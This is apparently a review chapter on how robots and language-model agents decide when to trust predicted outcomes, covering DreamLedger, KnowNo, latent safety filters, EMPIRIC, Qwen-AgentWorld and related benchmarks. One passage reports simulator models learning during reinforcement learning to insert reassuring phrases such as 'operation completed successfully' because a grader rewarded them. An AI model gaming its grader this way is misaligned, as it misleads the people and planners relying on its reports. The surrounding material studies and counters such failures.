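This matters when the robot has to decide whether to act. Suppose it faces 100 full cups beside laptops. A successful push gains 1 point and an error loses 19, so the threshold for pushing is a 95% chance of success. For each cup, the robot's prediction set contains only the outcome "stays upright". This is right for all 95 cups in plain view and wrong for all 5 that are half-hidden, so coverage is 95%. If the robot pushes every cup, it gains 95 points on the visible ones and loses 95 on the hidden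 ones, for a total of zero. It would keep the 95 points if it left the five hidden cups alone, but it can't identify them from the coverage figure.

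## What should a system do instead of trusting its simulation?

In the example of the 100 full cups, leaving a cup alone scores zero. In a real kitchen, someone still wants the cup moved, and the robot may already be holding it, so a robot that doesn't rely on a prediction needs another option. It can look again from another angle, plan less far ahead, ask a person, switch to an action known to be safe, or stop.

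Stopping can be dangerous or cause damage. A car that brakes to a halt on a motorway endangers everyone behind it, and a robot arm that freezes while tilting a full cup of coffee spills it. A robot that refuses every prediction may also never finish its task. In *DreamLedger*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) flew a simulated drone through indoor corridors that extended beyond the range of its sensors. When the drone ignored all predictions about the space it couldn't yet see, it failed to reach its goal in all 60 flights.

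### When a look is worth its price

Suppose a prediction is right with probability $p$, and the robot can either act on it or pay for a look first. Acting on a wrong prediction costs $C_\text{burn}$ (Li and colleagues call a failed prediction that the planner relied on a "burn"), so acting costs $(1-p)\,C_\text{burn}$ on average. Looking always costs $C_\text{look}$. Acting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_\text{burn} < C_\text{look}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1 - \frac{C_\text{look}}{C_\text{burn}}.$$

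A robot can decide whether to look before pushing by using the earlier threshold for answering, with seconds in place of points. On a real robot arm, Li and colleagues measured 4.0 seconds for a look and 21.7 seconds for a failed push, which gives a threshold of 1 − 4.0/21.7, or 81.6%. At 90% confidence, pushing without looking wastes 2.2 seconds on average, less than the 4.0 seconds for a look, so the robot should push. At 70%, it wastes 6.5 seconds, so the robot should look.

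The threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be, as with the paper cup and the coffee. It is 20% if the robot can put a misplaced block back in 5 seconds, and 99% if the mistake breaks something worth 400 seconds of work.

The rule also assumes that a look removes all the risk. If a push after a look succeeds only with probability $q$, the threshold falls to $q - C_\text{look}/C_\text{burn}$. With $q$ = 0.9 it would be 71.6% instead of 81.6%, because the 4-second look reduces the risk by less. If the camera can't see behind the cup from any angle, $q$ is no higher than $p$ and looking is a waste of time.

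### A track record for predictions

The rule needs a value for $p$. Li and colleagues' system, DreamLedger, estimates it from how similar predictions have turned out, much as meteorologists keep records of their forecasts. They call the estimate "credit". It works with an existing world model, which it doesn't change:

1. When the planner relies on a prediction, the system saves it as a claim with a fixed test, for example that the object will end up within 4 cm of a given point.
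2. When the robot can see the result, the system marks the claim as right or wrong. It discards the claim if sensor noise or an error in the robot's estimate of its own position could explain the mismatch.
3. It files the result by operating condition (such as the type of object), region and horizon, meaning how far ahead the prediction looked.
4. Before the planner relies on another prediction of that kind, the system looks up how often such claims have come true and turns this into credit.
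5. If the credit reaches the threshold, the planner uses the prediction. Otherwise the robot plans a shorter distance ahead or makes an extra observation.

The drone can get an extra observation by flying to a better viewpoint. If that doesn't help, it moves forward slowly through space its sensors have confirmed to be empty. As a last resort, it touches the uncertain area.

The test in step 1 needs care because it can count chance variation in the world as model error. In one of the simulations, contact with the table varied so much that identical pushes ended about 3.4 cm apart. With a tolerance of 2.5 cm, even an accurate model would have failed the test on about half its claims.

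A category with few results gives a poor estimate, so the system merges any category with fewer than 25 results with broader ones. Only 6 or 7 of the 39 categories reached 25 in the drone's warm-up flights, so the full version also uses the world model's confidence and a small network that takes the model's internal state as input.

A track record can expose errors that ensemble disagreement misses because all the models share them, but only if its categories separate cases that differ. If the system files wet and dry tables together, successes on dry tables hide failures on wet ones. When Li and colleagues assigned about 11,000 results to categories at random, the record identified risky predictions no better than a single overall average did.

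### Twelve failures before the first refusal

In one trial on the real arm, the robot's record of past predictions changed its decision. The robot had 14 actions to push a cylinder to a goal. All 52 of its predictions about cylinders during warm-up had been correct, so its credit stood at 100%. The first prediction of the trial was also correct, but the next 12 were wrong by 5.5 to 6.3 cm, against a tolerance of 4 cm. This lowered the credit to 53/65, or 81.54%, just under the threshold of 81.6%, so the robot refused to use the next prediction. It used its last action for an exploratory touch and did not reach the goal.

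The refusal came late because the record of successes was long. A cylinder with only 5 successes would have fallen below the threshold after 2 failures, while one with 530 would have needed 120 failures. A developer could count only the last 20 results, so that 4 failures would be enough to trigger a refusal. But a model that is right 90% of the time, and so deserves to be trusted, fails at least 4 times in 20 about 13% of the time. Counting only recent results therefore allows a faster response to real changes but causes more false alarms.

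If the robot stops using predictions about cylinders, it also stops finding out whether they have become accurate again, so it gets no evidence for reversing the refusal. Li and colleagues didn't test how the system recovers when conditions improve. Similarly, the record covers only predictions the planner chose to use. In the drone simulation with the weakest world model, claims about paths the drone had not taken failed 10 points more often than claims it had acted on in the same categories.

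Li and colleagues tested whether the refusals were justified by having a simulated robot in a simple two-dimensional maze act on a random sample of the predictions it would have refused. At two of the three thresholds they tried, these predictions failed 31% to 34% of the time, compared with 17% to 21% for the predictions the system allowed. In worlds with extra obstacles in one region, the refused predictions failed 50% to 77% of the time and the allowed ones 19% to 21%. Random checks like these would also keep the system's record of a refused category up to date, but in a real kitchen some would break cups.

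### What the refusals gained

Any system that uses fewer predictions will have fewer failed ones, so a fair test must compare systems that refuse equally often. Li and colleagues compared DreamLedger with a system that refused predictions at random, at the same rate. In ten new runs of a simulated pushing task, the share of used predictions that failed was 4.8 percentage points lower with DreamLedger (95% interval 0.8 to 8.7). The robot also made about 0.28 fewer exploratory touches (probes) per task.

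The 4.8 points refer to predictions, not tasks. DreamLedger's task completion rate was 2.9 points higher than random refusal's in the same ten runs, but the interval ran from −0.8 to 6.7, so there may have been no difference. When Li and colleagues added the ten original runs, the difference was 3.8 points, with an interval of 1.0 to 6.7.

The original runs also compared versions of the system with parts removed. (The row for random refusals covers nine of the ten runs.)

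| Version | Tasks completed | Probes per task | Predictions used per task | Share of those that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 90% | 0.55 | 4.5 | 9.2% |
| Random refusals at the same rate | 85% | 0.85 | 4.1 | 10.6% |
| Credit without the history | 93% | 1.00 | 6.5 | 11.1% |
| History wiped before each task | 73% | 0.97 | 0.3 | 12.4% |
| Simple success counts for each category | 86% | 0.52 | 4.6 | 8.5% |

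The version without the history completed slightly more tasks, but it probed almost twice as often. When the system kept nothing between tasks, it rarely had enough evidence to trust a prediction, and completion fell to 73%. Simple counting did nearly as well as the full system, so most of the benefit came from keeping the record.

Caution lowered the success rate more in the maze. With extra obstacles in one region, the full system relied on 53% fewer failing predictions than the version without the history, but reached the goal in 29% of attempts instead of 39%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad an unfinished task is compared with a failed prediction. Li and colleagues estimate that in the ordinary maze the full system is the better choice as long as an unfinished task is less than about 110 times as bad as a failed prediction. In the pushing task, the break-even point was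 about 14 times.

The tradeoff was better for the drone. With the weakest model, DreamLedger cut the number of failed predictions per 20 flights from 50 to 19, and the drone reached its goal in 68% of flights with or without it. But the drone didn't collide less often with DreamLedger, so most of the failed predictions it avoided would probably have done little harm.

### The trials on a real arm

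Li and colleagues then ran 63 trials on a Franka robot arm, which had 14 actions to push an object into a circle of 6 cm radius. Some of the objects were slippery or had irregular shapes. The robot used DreamLedger in a third of the trials, trusted every prediction in another third, and randomly refused 48% of predictions about slippery and irregular objects in the rest.

| Method | Tasks completed | Failed predictions per trial | Probes per trial | Time per trial |
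| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamLedger | 18 of 21 | 1.19 | 3.24 | 163 s |
| Trust every prediction | 20 of 21 | 1.19 | 0 | 117 s |
| Random refusals | 21 of 21 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 105 s |

DreamLedger finished the fewest tasks, took the longest, and didn't reduce the number of failed predictions. Much of the trouble came from the probes. When the robot refused a prediction, it was supposed to touch the object and learn from the result, but the touch went only 1.5 cm deep and could stop short of a slippery object. In two trials the robot used all 14 actions on probes and didn't finish the task.

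After trial 27, Li and colleagues lengthened the touch to 5 cm. DreamLedger then completed all 11 of its tasks, compared with 11 of 12 for the robot that trusted everything and 12 of 12 for the robot that refused at random. These samples are too small to rank the three methods on task completion. DreamLedger's failed predictions fell to 0.73 per trial, compared with 1.58 for the robot that trusted everything. But DreamLedger also predicts the results of its probes, and counting the errors in those predictions raises its figure to 1.64.

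The probes also took much longer than the 4-second look used to calculate the 81.6% threshold. After the repair, a probe took 27.4 seconds on average and an ordinary push took 26.7. The threshold is negative when a failed push takes less time than a probe, so if saving time was the only goal, the robot should never have probed. A developer who adopts the rule needs to measure how long the robot's actual fallback takes.

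### Looking before committing

DreamLedger still lets the robot act on a prediction with a good enough record. The system in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) is stricter. It can use predictions to eliminate candidate plans, but it commits to a plan only if observations support everything the plan requires.

A household robot might have to cool an apple and put it in the microwave. A language model writes several plans and lists the conditions each one requires, such as the apple being on the counter or the microwave being open. The system stores its observations and predictions separately. For each unknown condition, a predictor estimates the probability that it holds, with a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty. If the probability is close to 50% or the uncertainty is high, the system goes and looks. Otherwise it records the prediction and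 drops every plan that conflicts with it.

The predictor takes only observed facts as input. If its own earlier predictions were also inputs, a wrong prediction that the apple is in the fridge might lead it to predict that the fridge is open, and each prediction would make the next one look more certain.

Before the robot acts, a verifier checks the best remaining plan against the store of observed facts. Qu proves that

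$$P(\text{plan is feasible}) \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_{p \in Q} \varepsilon(p),$$

where $Q$ is the set of facts the robot looked up and $\varepsilon(p)$ is the chance that it misread fact $p$. With five facts and a 1% chance of misreading each, the plan is feasible with at least 95% probability. The predictor's errors don't appear in the bound, because nothing it predicts can satisfy the verifier. The bound does assume that the robot's initial observations are correct and that the verifier approves a plan only when the observed facts really make it feasible.

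Wrong predictions can still waste effort. If the predictor is wrongly confident that the apple is in the fridge, the system drops the plans that start at the counter, including the right one, and has to plan again. Even when the prediction is correct, a plan that needs the apple to be in the fridge will fail the final check if the robot has only predicted this. Correct predictions therefore save looks mainly by ruling out rival plans.

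On ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks, the method succeeded 98.7% of the time, against 98.3% for the best earlier system, a difference of less than one task. Better evidence for the idea is that removing the verifier raised the failure rate from 2% to 9% and the number of replans from 3 to 6. The system also needed practice to reach its high success rate, which rose from 88% to about 98% over three or four rounds of learning from its failures.

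### Asking a person

A robot may be uncertain about what a person wants, and it can't resolve that with a camera. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, was an early method for deciding when a robot should ask for help.

A language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers the multiple-choice question, and the system uses its probability for each letter as a score. Suppose the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl, 30% to the metal bowl and less than 10% to each of the others. The system uses conformal prediction to set a cut-off from 400 earlier scenarios with known answers. If the cut-off is 15%, both bowls score above it and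 the robot asks which one to use. If it is 35%, only the plastic bowl does, and the robot goes ahead. Choosing a higher target success rate lowers the cut-off, so the robot asks more often.

Asking a person to choose from the prediction set turns a guarantee about the set into one about finished tasks. If the set contains the right option 85% of the time and the person picks it whenever it is there, the task will be completed at least 85% of the time. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score a whole sequence by the correct step in which the planner is least confident. They calibrate on whole sequences because the robot's actions determine which later steps it faces. In their tests, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the alternatives.

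The guarantee holds only if the person always answers correctly, new scenarios resemble the earlier ones, and the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. If the robot asks for help in 40% of tasks and the person answers wrongly 5% of the time, the success rate can fall by up to 2 percentage points.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their robot samples several possible movements, and a world model imagines the result of each. One AI model describes the imagined results in words, and another chooses among the descriptions or answers "none of the above". Conformal prediction turns the choice into a set, which determines what the robot does:

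- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several remain, it asks the person which result they want.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and guide the arm, and it learns from the correction.

Answering a question takes a person much less effort than guiding the arm, so it is useful to separate these cases. In ambiguous situations, this approach did 30% better than earlier methods that did not calibrate the choice. However, the descriptions are only as accurate as the world model.

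A robot should also not ask for help merely because it could act in several ways. Yuan and colleagues point out that a robot may be undecided between many good ways to grasp a cup. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robots called on an expert when uncertainty was high, and a learned uncertainty score picked better moments to call than the spread of the robot's own action probabilities did.

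### Overriding a risky action

A safety filter can act within the half second it takes a cup to tip, which is too short for a person to answer. It checks each action the robot's main policy proposes and replaces it with a safer one if necessary. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) builds such a filter on a learned world model.

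The filter uses a safety value $V(z)$ for each imagined state $z$. Leaving out a discount factor, it is

$$V(z) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Bigr\},$$

where $\ell(z)$ is a margin that is negative in a failed state, and $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. The value is therefore the worst margin along the best path the robot could still take. Ordinary planning adds up rewards, so many good steps can make up for one disaster, but with a minimum they can't. If the proposed action leads to a state whose value is below a small limit, the filter carries out the action with the highest safety value instead.

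Errors in the world model can make this calculation wrong. Seo and colleagues describe a simulated car whose world model was trained on data with no examples of driving into a certain forbidden area. When the model simulated the car entering that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter built on this model would classify the move as safe.

Their solution is to treat unfamiliar states as failures. They measure ensemble disagreement $u$, with the part due to chance removed, and replace the margin with

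$$\tilde\ell = \min\bigl\{\ell,\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\bigr\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ sets the scale. A state with a comfortable margin of 0.8 gets −0.5 if $u$ is 1.5 and $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ are both 1. Because the safety value looks ahead, the filter steers away before the robot arrives at the unfamiliar state.

The test used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions.

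| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, with chance included in the uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Treating unfamiliar states as failures halved the failure rate compared with no filter. The filter also replaced more than a third of the robot's actions and caused more timeouts. When the uncertainty measure included randomness in outcomes, failures fell by another 2 percentage points, but the robot ran out of time in 28% of trials. If a success scores 1 and a timeout scores 0, this extra caution raises the average score only when a failure scores below −9.

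The filter gives no formal guarantee against failure. Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction from familiar movements only, since by definition they had no examples of unfamiliar ones. This limits how often the filter raises a false alarm, but it doesn't establish how many dangerous states the filter catches. They also assume the robot starts in a safe, familiar state. If it starts somewhere unfamiliar, the filter has to find a way out using a model that wasn't trained on those surroundings.

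### Experiments, and actions that cannot be undone

A robot can also reduce its uncertainty by experimenting. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a physics engine that lacks some mechanism, such as glue that hardens or wind from a fan. The agent writes code for the missing mechanism and uses the robot's observations to estimate a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity. It then simulates every candidate plan many times with different values from those ranges. If enough simulations succeed, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise, the agent changes the plan or runs an experiment, preferably one whose outcome differs most between the plausible values.

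In a task called Balloons, the robot releases balloons tied to a box so that the box rises and settles within a certain height range. It can't take back a release, and balloons burst if they hit the ceiling. Liang and colleagues ran each version of the agent five times on each of five simulated tasks:

| Version | Balloons | Boil and Fan | Domino and Bridge | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
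| Full agent | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 25 of 25 |
| Without explicit uncertainty | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 21 of 25 |
| Without the fitting tool | 2 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 20 of 25 |

All five failures on Balloons were burst balloons. In one of them, the agent without explicit uncertainty trusted a simulation in which the box stopped 15 mm short of the ceiling, although earlier boxes had overshot the predictions by more than that. The full agent used its past errors to reject a release with such a small margin.

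Explicit uncertainty didn't help in Boil, where the robot fills and heats jugs of water, or in Fan, where it moves a ball with air. In Fan, the agent without explicit uncertainty needed 1,851 steps on average, while the full agent needed 2,475. Cautious choices such as braking the ball with an opposing fan worked over a wide range of conditions, so the exact values mattered less.

Liang and colleagues conclude that explicit uncertainty matters most when the robot can't undo its actions. This agrees with the look-or-act rule, since the threshold rises when failure does more harm, but the evidence is weak. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 5 of 5 against 3 of 5 would occur about 44% of the time. The version without explicit uncertainty also lacked the information about sensor noise and the method for smoothing observations, so the comparison can't show which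 difference mattered. Careful planning also took longer, with a typical run lasting 107 minutes for the full agent and 64 minutes for an agent without a supplied simulator.

### Choosing a fallback

| System | What it does when in doubt | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DreamLedger | Plans less far ahead, looks again or probes | Feedback on past predictions, with enough results in each category |
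| Active Epistemic Control | Looks up the missing fact | Facts that the robot can observe before it commits |
| KnowNo | Asks which option is right | A person who is available and answers correctly |
| Safety filter | Replaces the action | A safe action within reach, and a familiar starting state |
| EMPIRIC | Changes the plan or runs an experiment | Experiments that do no lasting harm |

The half-hidden cup could need several of these in turn. Before touching it, the robot can settle the question about the handle by moving its camera, which takes a few seconds. If there are two cups and the instruction doesn't make clear which one to move, the robot has to ask the person. Once the arm is pushing, both options are too slow, and the robot needs a safe action worked out beforehand, such as easing off the pressure while keeping a finger against the cup. On a wet table even that may fail, because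 the cup can keep sliding after the arm has stopped.

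## Can language-model agents tell when their imagined outcomes are wrong?

Language-model agents also take actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a file or placing an order. To predict the results of its actions, an agent can use a language model as its world model. The model receives a description of the current situation and one candidate action, and writes a prediction of the next state, such as the text a terminal would print. The agent gets a prediction for each candidate, scores the predictions by how well they serve its goal, and carries out the action with the best score.

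The approach goes back to *Reasoning via Planning* (2023), in which Hao and colleagues prompted a language model to act as a world model for its own reasoning. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such simulators, describes two ways of writing the forecast. A simulator for a text game can write out the whole new state. Many web simulators predict only the change, because a web page may run to thousands of words and a click usually changes only a few elements.

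A written forecast usually comes without a probability, so "the customer accepts the refund" reads the same whether the model would write it in 99 of 100 attempts or in 40. In an example from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a trained simulator considers several plausible customer replies in its reasoning but includes only one in its forecast. A planner that reads only the forecast doesn't see the alternatives.

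The accuracy of such forecasts depends on the environment. In *R-WoM* (2025), models had to pick the true next screen from two similar ones and succeeded more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Writing the next state from scratch is harder. According to *From Word to World* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time in a text game about science experiments, and 73% after seeing three examples. In a simulated online shop, the accuracy of prompted models levelled off in the mid-50s.

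### A model trained to simulate

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two models that Alibaba's Qwen Team trained specifically as simulators. They have 35 billion and 397 billion parameters and imitate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines, websites and Android phones. Both first learned from recordings of real interactions. The team then fine-tuned them on examples that include reasoning about the next state before the prediction itself, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which another language model graded each prediction.

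During this last stage, the models learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into their predictions because the grader scored those predictions higher. Training against a grader can produce reassuring wording unrelated to accuracy. The team countered this partly by basing a tenth of the reward on programs that check whether a prediction is right.

To measure accuracy, the team built AgentWorldBench, a set of 2,170 test cases. It recorded agents at work in real environments and asked each simulator to predict what the environment had returned. A judge model, GPT-5.2, compared the prediction with the real output and graded its format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism and completeness. The contents of a file had to match exactly, while a process number only had to look plausible. The grades are scaled from 0 to 100:

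| Simulator | All seven environments | Terminal | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 58.7 | 57.7 | 37.8 |
| The same model before this training | 54.7 | 55.3 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 53.7 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.6 | 59.2 | 35.1 |

A prediction with the correct format but wrong facts still earns marks, so a grade of 58.7 doesn't mean that 58.7% of the predictions were right. Every simulator got its lowest grades on search, probably because search results depend on facts that keep changing.

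The team also counted right and wrong predictions in the reasoning of a 35-billion-parameter agent working in a terminal. Before the agent was trained as a simulator, 69.9% of its explicit predictions matched the terminal's output, and afterwards 78.3% did. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting a mailing-list address. Before the training, the agent predicted that changing the routing settings would be enough, tried several variations and ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject an unknown recipient before checking the routing, and fixed the list of recipients instead.

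At 78.3% accuracy per prediction, five independent predictions in a row would all be right 29% of the time, up from 17% before training. The agent would do better if it could identify the 21.7% that are wrong and run a harmless test before relying on them, but average accuracy doesn't show whether it can. The simulator's reasoning does contain signs of doubt. In 129 examples, the team found 1,347 places where the model wrote "Wait!" and reconsidered, sometimes because it could not work out a program's output without running it. A planner would need to know whether forecasts with more reconsidering are more often wrong, and this count doesn't establish that.

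### Worlds with other players

A terminal mostly changes when the agent acts, but in a market or a war game other people act at the same time, and the agent can't see their plans. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models as simulators of two such worlds. One is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders that all take effect at once. The other is Polymarket, a betting market where the price of a share can be read as the probability of an event.

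Ni and colleagues built the tests from about 22,000 recorded seven-player games and 79 million market orders. They prompted two commercial models, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol, and fine-tuned two small open ones, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, on 20,000 examples from each world. Each model predicted the next state twice, once with every player's actions in the input and once with only the agent's own. The difference between the two matters because

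$$P(o \mid h, a) = \sum_{b} P(b \mid h, a)\; P(o \mid h, a, b),$$

where $h$ is the history, $a$ the agent's action, $b$ the other players' actions and $o$ the outcome. The last factor describes how the world responds to a full set of actions, and the factor before it describes what the others are likely to do.

The models learned how the board responds to orders much better than how the other players behave. Given every player's orders, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted the whole next board correctly 65% of the time. Given only the agent's orders, it was correct 21% of the time overall and under 2% of the time in the phases where armies move and fight. With 16 times as much training data, the overall figures rose to 94% and 24%, so more data of the same kind hardly helped when the other players' orders were missing.

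A low score is partly unavoidable, since no forecaster can name the exact board when six opponents are still free to choose. But the models also wrote out one board instead of several with probabilities, which is a problem for a planner. Suppose an attack succeeds unless a neighbour helps the defender, and neighbours help 40% of the time. The most likely board shows the attack succeeding. A simulator that always outputs the most likely board would therefore show a plan with five such independent attacks working every time, although its real chance of success is 0.6⁵, or 8%.

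Ni and colleagues measured how much worse plans do in the real game than in a language model's simulation of it. DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, played the agent from 500 starting positions for ten phases. It first played inside each language model, which saw only the agent's orders and imagined the rest. The researchers then replayed the same orders in the real game engine, with DipNet also playing the opponents. A game counted as a success if the agent finished with at least as many supply centres, the territories that decide the game, as it started with.

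| Simulator | Success inside the simulator | Success of the same orders in the engine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 84% | 40% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61% | 38% |

A planner that used the 84% as its confidence would be overconfident by 44 points. Part of the gap arises because the replayed orders were fixed in advance. DipNet succeeded 65% of the time when it chose its orders in the engine and could react to each new board, so an agent that replans after every phase should have a smaller gap. It could still be too optimistic, because 83% is also well above 65%.

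Comparing more plans did not help either. Before each move, DipNet proposed several sets of orders, and the agent picked the set for which the simulator predicted the most supply centres. When the simulator also received the opponents' orders, a Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 examples picked from ten candidates nearly as well as the engine did. When it received only the agent's orders, the predicted gain kept growing with the number of candidates, up to 32, but the realised gain did not. The same selection effect made the best of 100 worthless pushes look good.

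A simulator can also predict different outcomes for two moves because it imagined different opponents' orders for each, even when the moves have the same effect. Ni and colleagues changed the agent's orders in ways that made no difference to the next board. When given only the agent's orders, the fine-tuned models still predicted a different board in 52% and 60% of these cases, partly because they could imagine different opponents' orders for each version. When the models were also given the opponents' orders, this fell to about 30%. A planner could reduce this error by imagining one set of opponents' orders and testing every candidate move against it, though the imagined orders might still be wrong.

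### When an agent can consult a simulator

In the tests so far, a fixed procedure decided when to simulate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) left that choice to the agent, which at each turn could act or first try the action in a simulator. They tested nine image-and-text models, all from 2025 or earlier, on four interactive tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding the way through 3D rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

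The simulator for these tasks was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were always right, and any failure to benefit from them came from how the agent used them. The table shows averages over the four tasks for six of the nine models.

| Model | Tasks in which it called the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
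| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | almost 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator available, two did slightly better and one did the same. When the instructions required the agents to simulate before every action, success fell further.

An agent that could tell when its own predictions were unreliable would call the simulator most on the tasks it usually fails. GPT-4o solved 2% of the Sokoban puzzles without the simulator but called it in only 5% of them, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved none and called it in 2%. GPT-5-mini called the simulator in 88% of the puzzles but solved none of them, compared with 3% without it.

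Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the ways forecasts went wrong in use. In the interactive tasks, agents often got stuck simulating and replanning without making progress. In other tasks, they misread the simulated result or lost track of the goal. Agents also used the simulator to confirm a single guess, and a plausible simulation of a wrong guess could reinforce the mistake. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents instead simulate several rival guesses and compare each result with what they can see.

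They also found that success was lower in tasks with more simulator calls. This doesn't establish that the calls reduced success, because agents may simulate more on harder tasks. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, each simulation also uses one of the agent's limited turns, which could explain some of the lower scores.

The same nine models answered questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never called it, six others called it for fewer than 10% of questions, and the two Llama models called it for about 37%. Accuracy hardly changed for any model. In this task the agent had to describe in words what it wanted to see, and a vague description produced an ambiguous picture that could mislead the agent.

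### Asking about the present

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, argue that agents need something other than better forecasts. They give the example of a driver about to change lanes when another car may be in the blind spot. A simulator can produce imagined futures in which the lane is clear, and the driver may then turn into the other car. The driver lacks information about the present and needs to look.

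Sampling futures is a poor way to detect this kind of ignorance. If there is a 5% chance that a car is in the blind spot, ten sampled futures will all show the blind spot empty about 60% of the time. Even when the samples vary, their variation mixes epistemic uncertainty about the blind spot, which a glance would settle, with aleatoric uncertainty about whether a visible car will swerve.

Kumar and colleagues propose that a world model should also store a belief, a probability for each possible current state given everything observed so far:

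$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

The agent can ask about this belief in ordinary language without proposing an action. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it may ask where the egg is. If the egg could be in any of seven places, the world model gives each a probability of about 14%. If the agent then searches two of them and finds nothing, their probabilities drop to zero and the other five rise to 20%.

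They tested this on three text games with three language models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. In this comparison, the simulator only warned the agent when a proposed action was impossible. Agents with both the belief and the simulator did better than the plain agent in every case, and generally better than agents with only one of the two. Sonnet 4.6 gained little in two of the games because it was already close to the maximum, but it improved substantially in the third, where it had to navigate a grid it could only partly see.

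Kumar and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that some hiding places were much more likely than others, and compared two versions of an agent, one that had the probability of each place and one that had only the list of possible places. Both completed about as many tasks, but the agent with the probabilities finished them sooner. With ten possible places and the distribution they used, the most likely place holds the object 42% of the time. Searching in order of probability takes 2.9 tries on average, compared with 5.5 in random order.

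The other gains are harder to interpret because Kumar and colleagues built the beliefs by hand from the games' rules for placing objects. In one task, Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. The egg was already in the garbage can, but the agent searched the fridge, shelves, cabinets and drawers until it ran out of actions. With the belief, it knew which places could hold an egg and found it. That help came from the game's rules as much as from a better way of representing uncertainty. A learned belief would contain errors, and an agent that trusted it might stop looking too early.

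*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) builds training targets from an agent's own statements about what it understands of its environment and what remains uncertain. Agents trained this way made better decisions than agents trained to predict the next observation. The researchers collected the statements only once, so they can be out of date by the time the agent has learned from them.

### Discounting steps that are poorly known

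*WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for navigating websites in which several simple agents first explore a site and record what each click led to. When the main agent later considers an action, it looks up the recorded result instead of having a language model imagine one. If no agent has tried the action, the lookup returns only a placeholder.

The agent looks several steps ahead in this way. A language model gives each simulated path $\hat\tau$ a value $V$, and the system reduces the value for every step that it knows poorly:

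$$\tilde V(\hat\tau) = V(\hat\tau) \prod_{(s,a) \in \hat\tau} \bigl(1 - U(s,a)\bigr),$$

where $U(s,a)$ is the uncertainty about what action $a$ does on page $s$. Suppose one path has a value of 0.9 and three steps with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. Its reduced value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.29. Another path has a value of only 0.6, but each of its three steps has an uncertainty of 0.05, so it keeps 0.51 and wins. The formula needs values that are never negative, because multiplying a bad score by a small number would make an uncertain path look better.

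The result depends entirely on $U$, and Cheng and colleagues don't explain how they calculate it. If $U$ reflects how often the explorers tried a step, it wouldn't account for pages that have changed since. A button that reliably added an item to the basket last week may now lead to a sold-out message. WebATLAS partly guards against this by replanning when a page differs too much from the expected one, but only after the agent has clicked.

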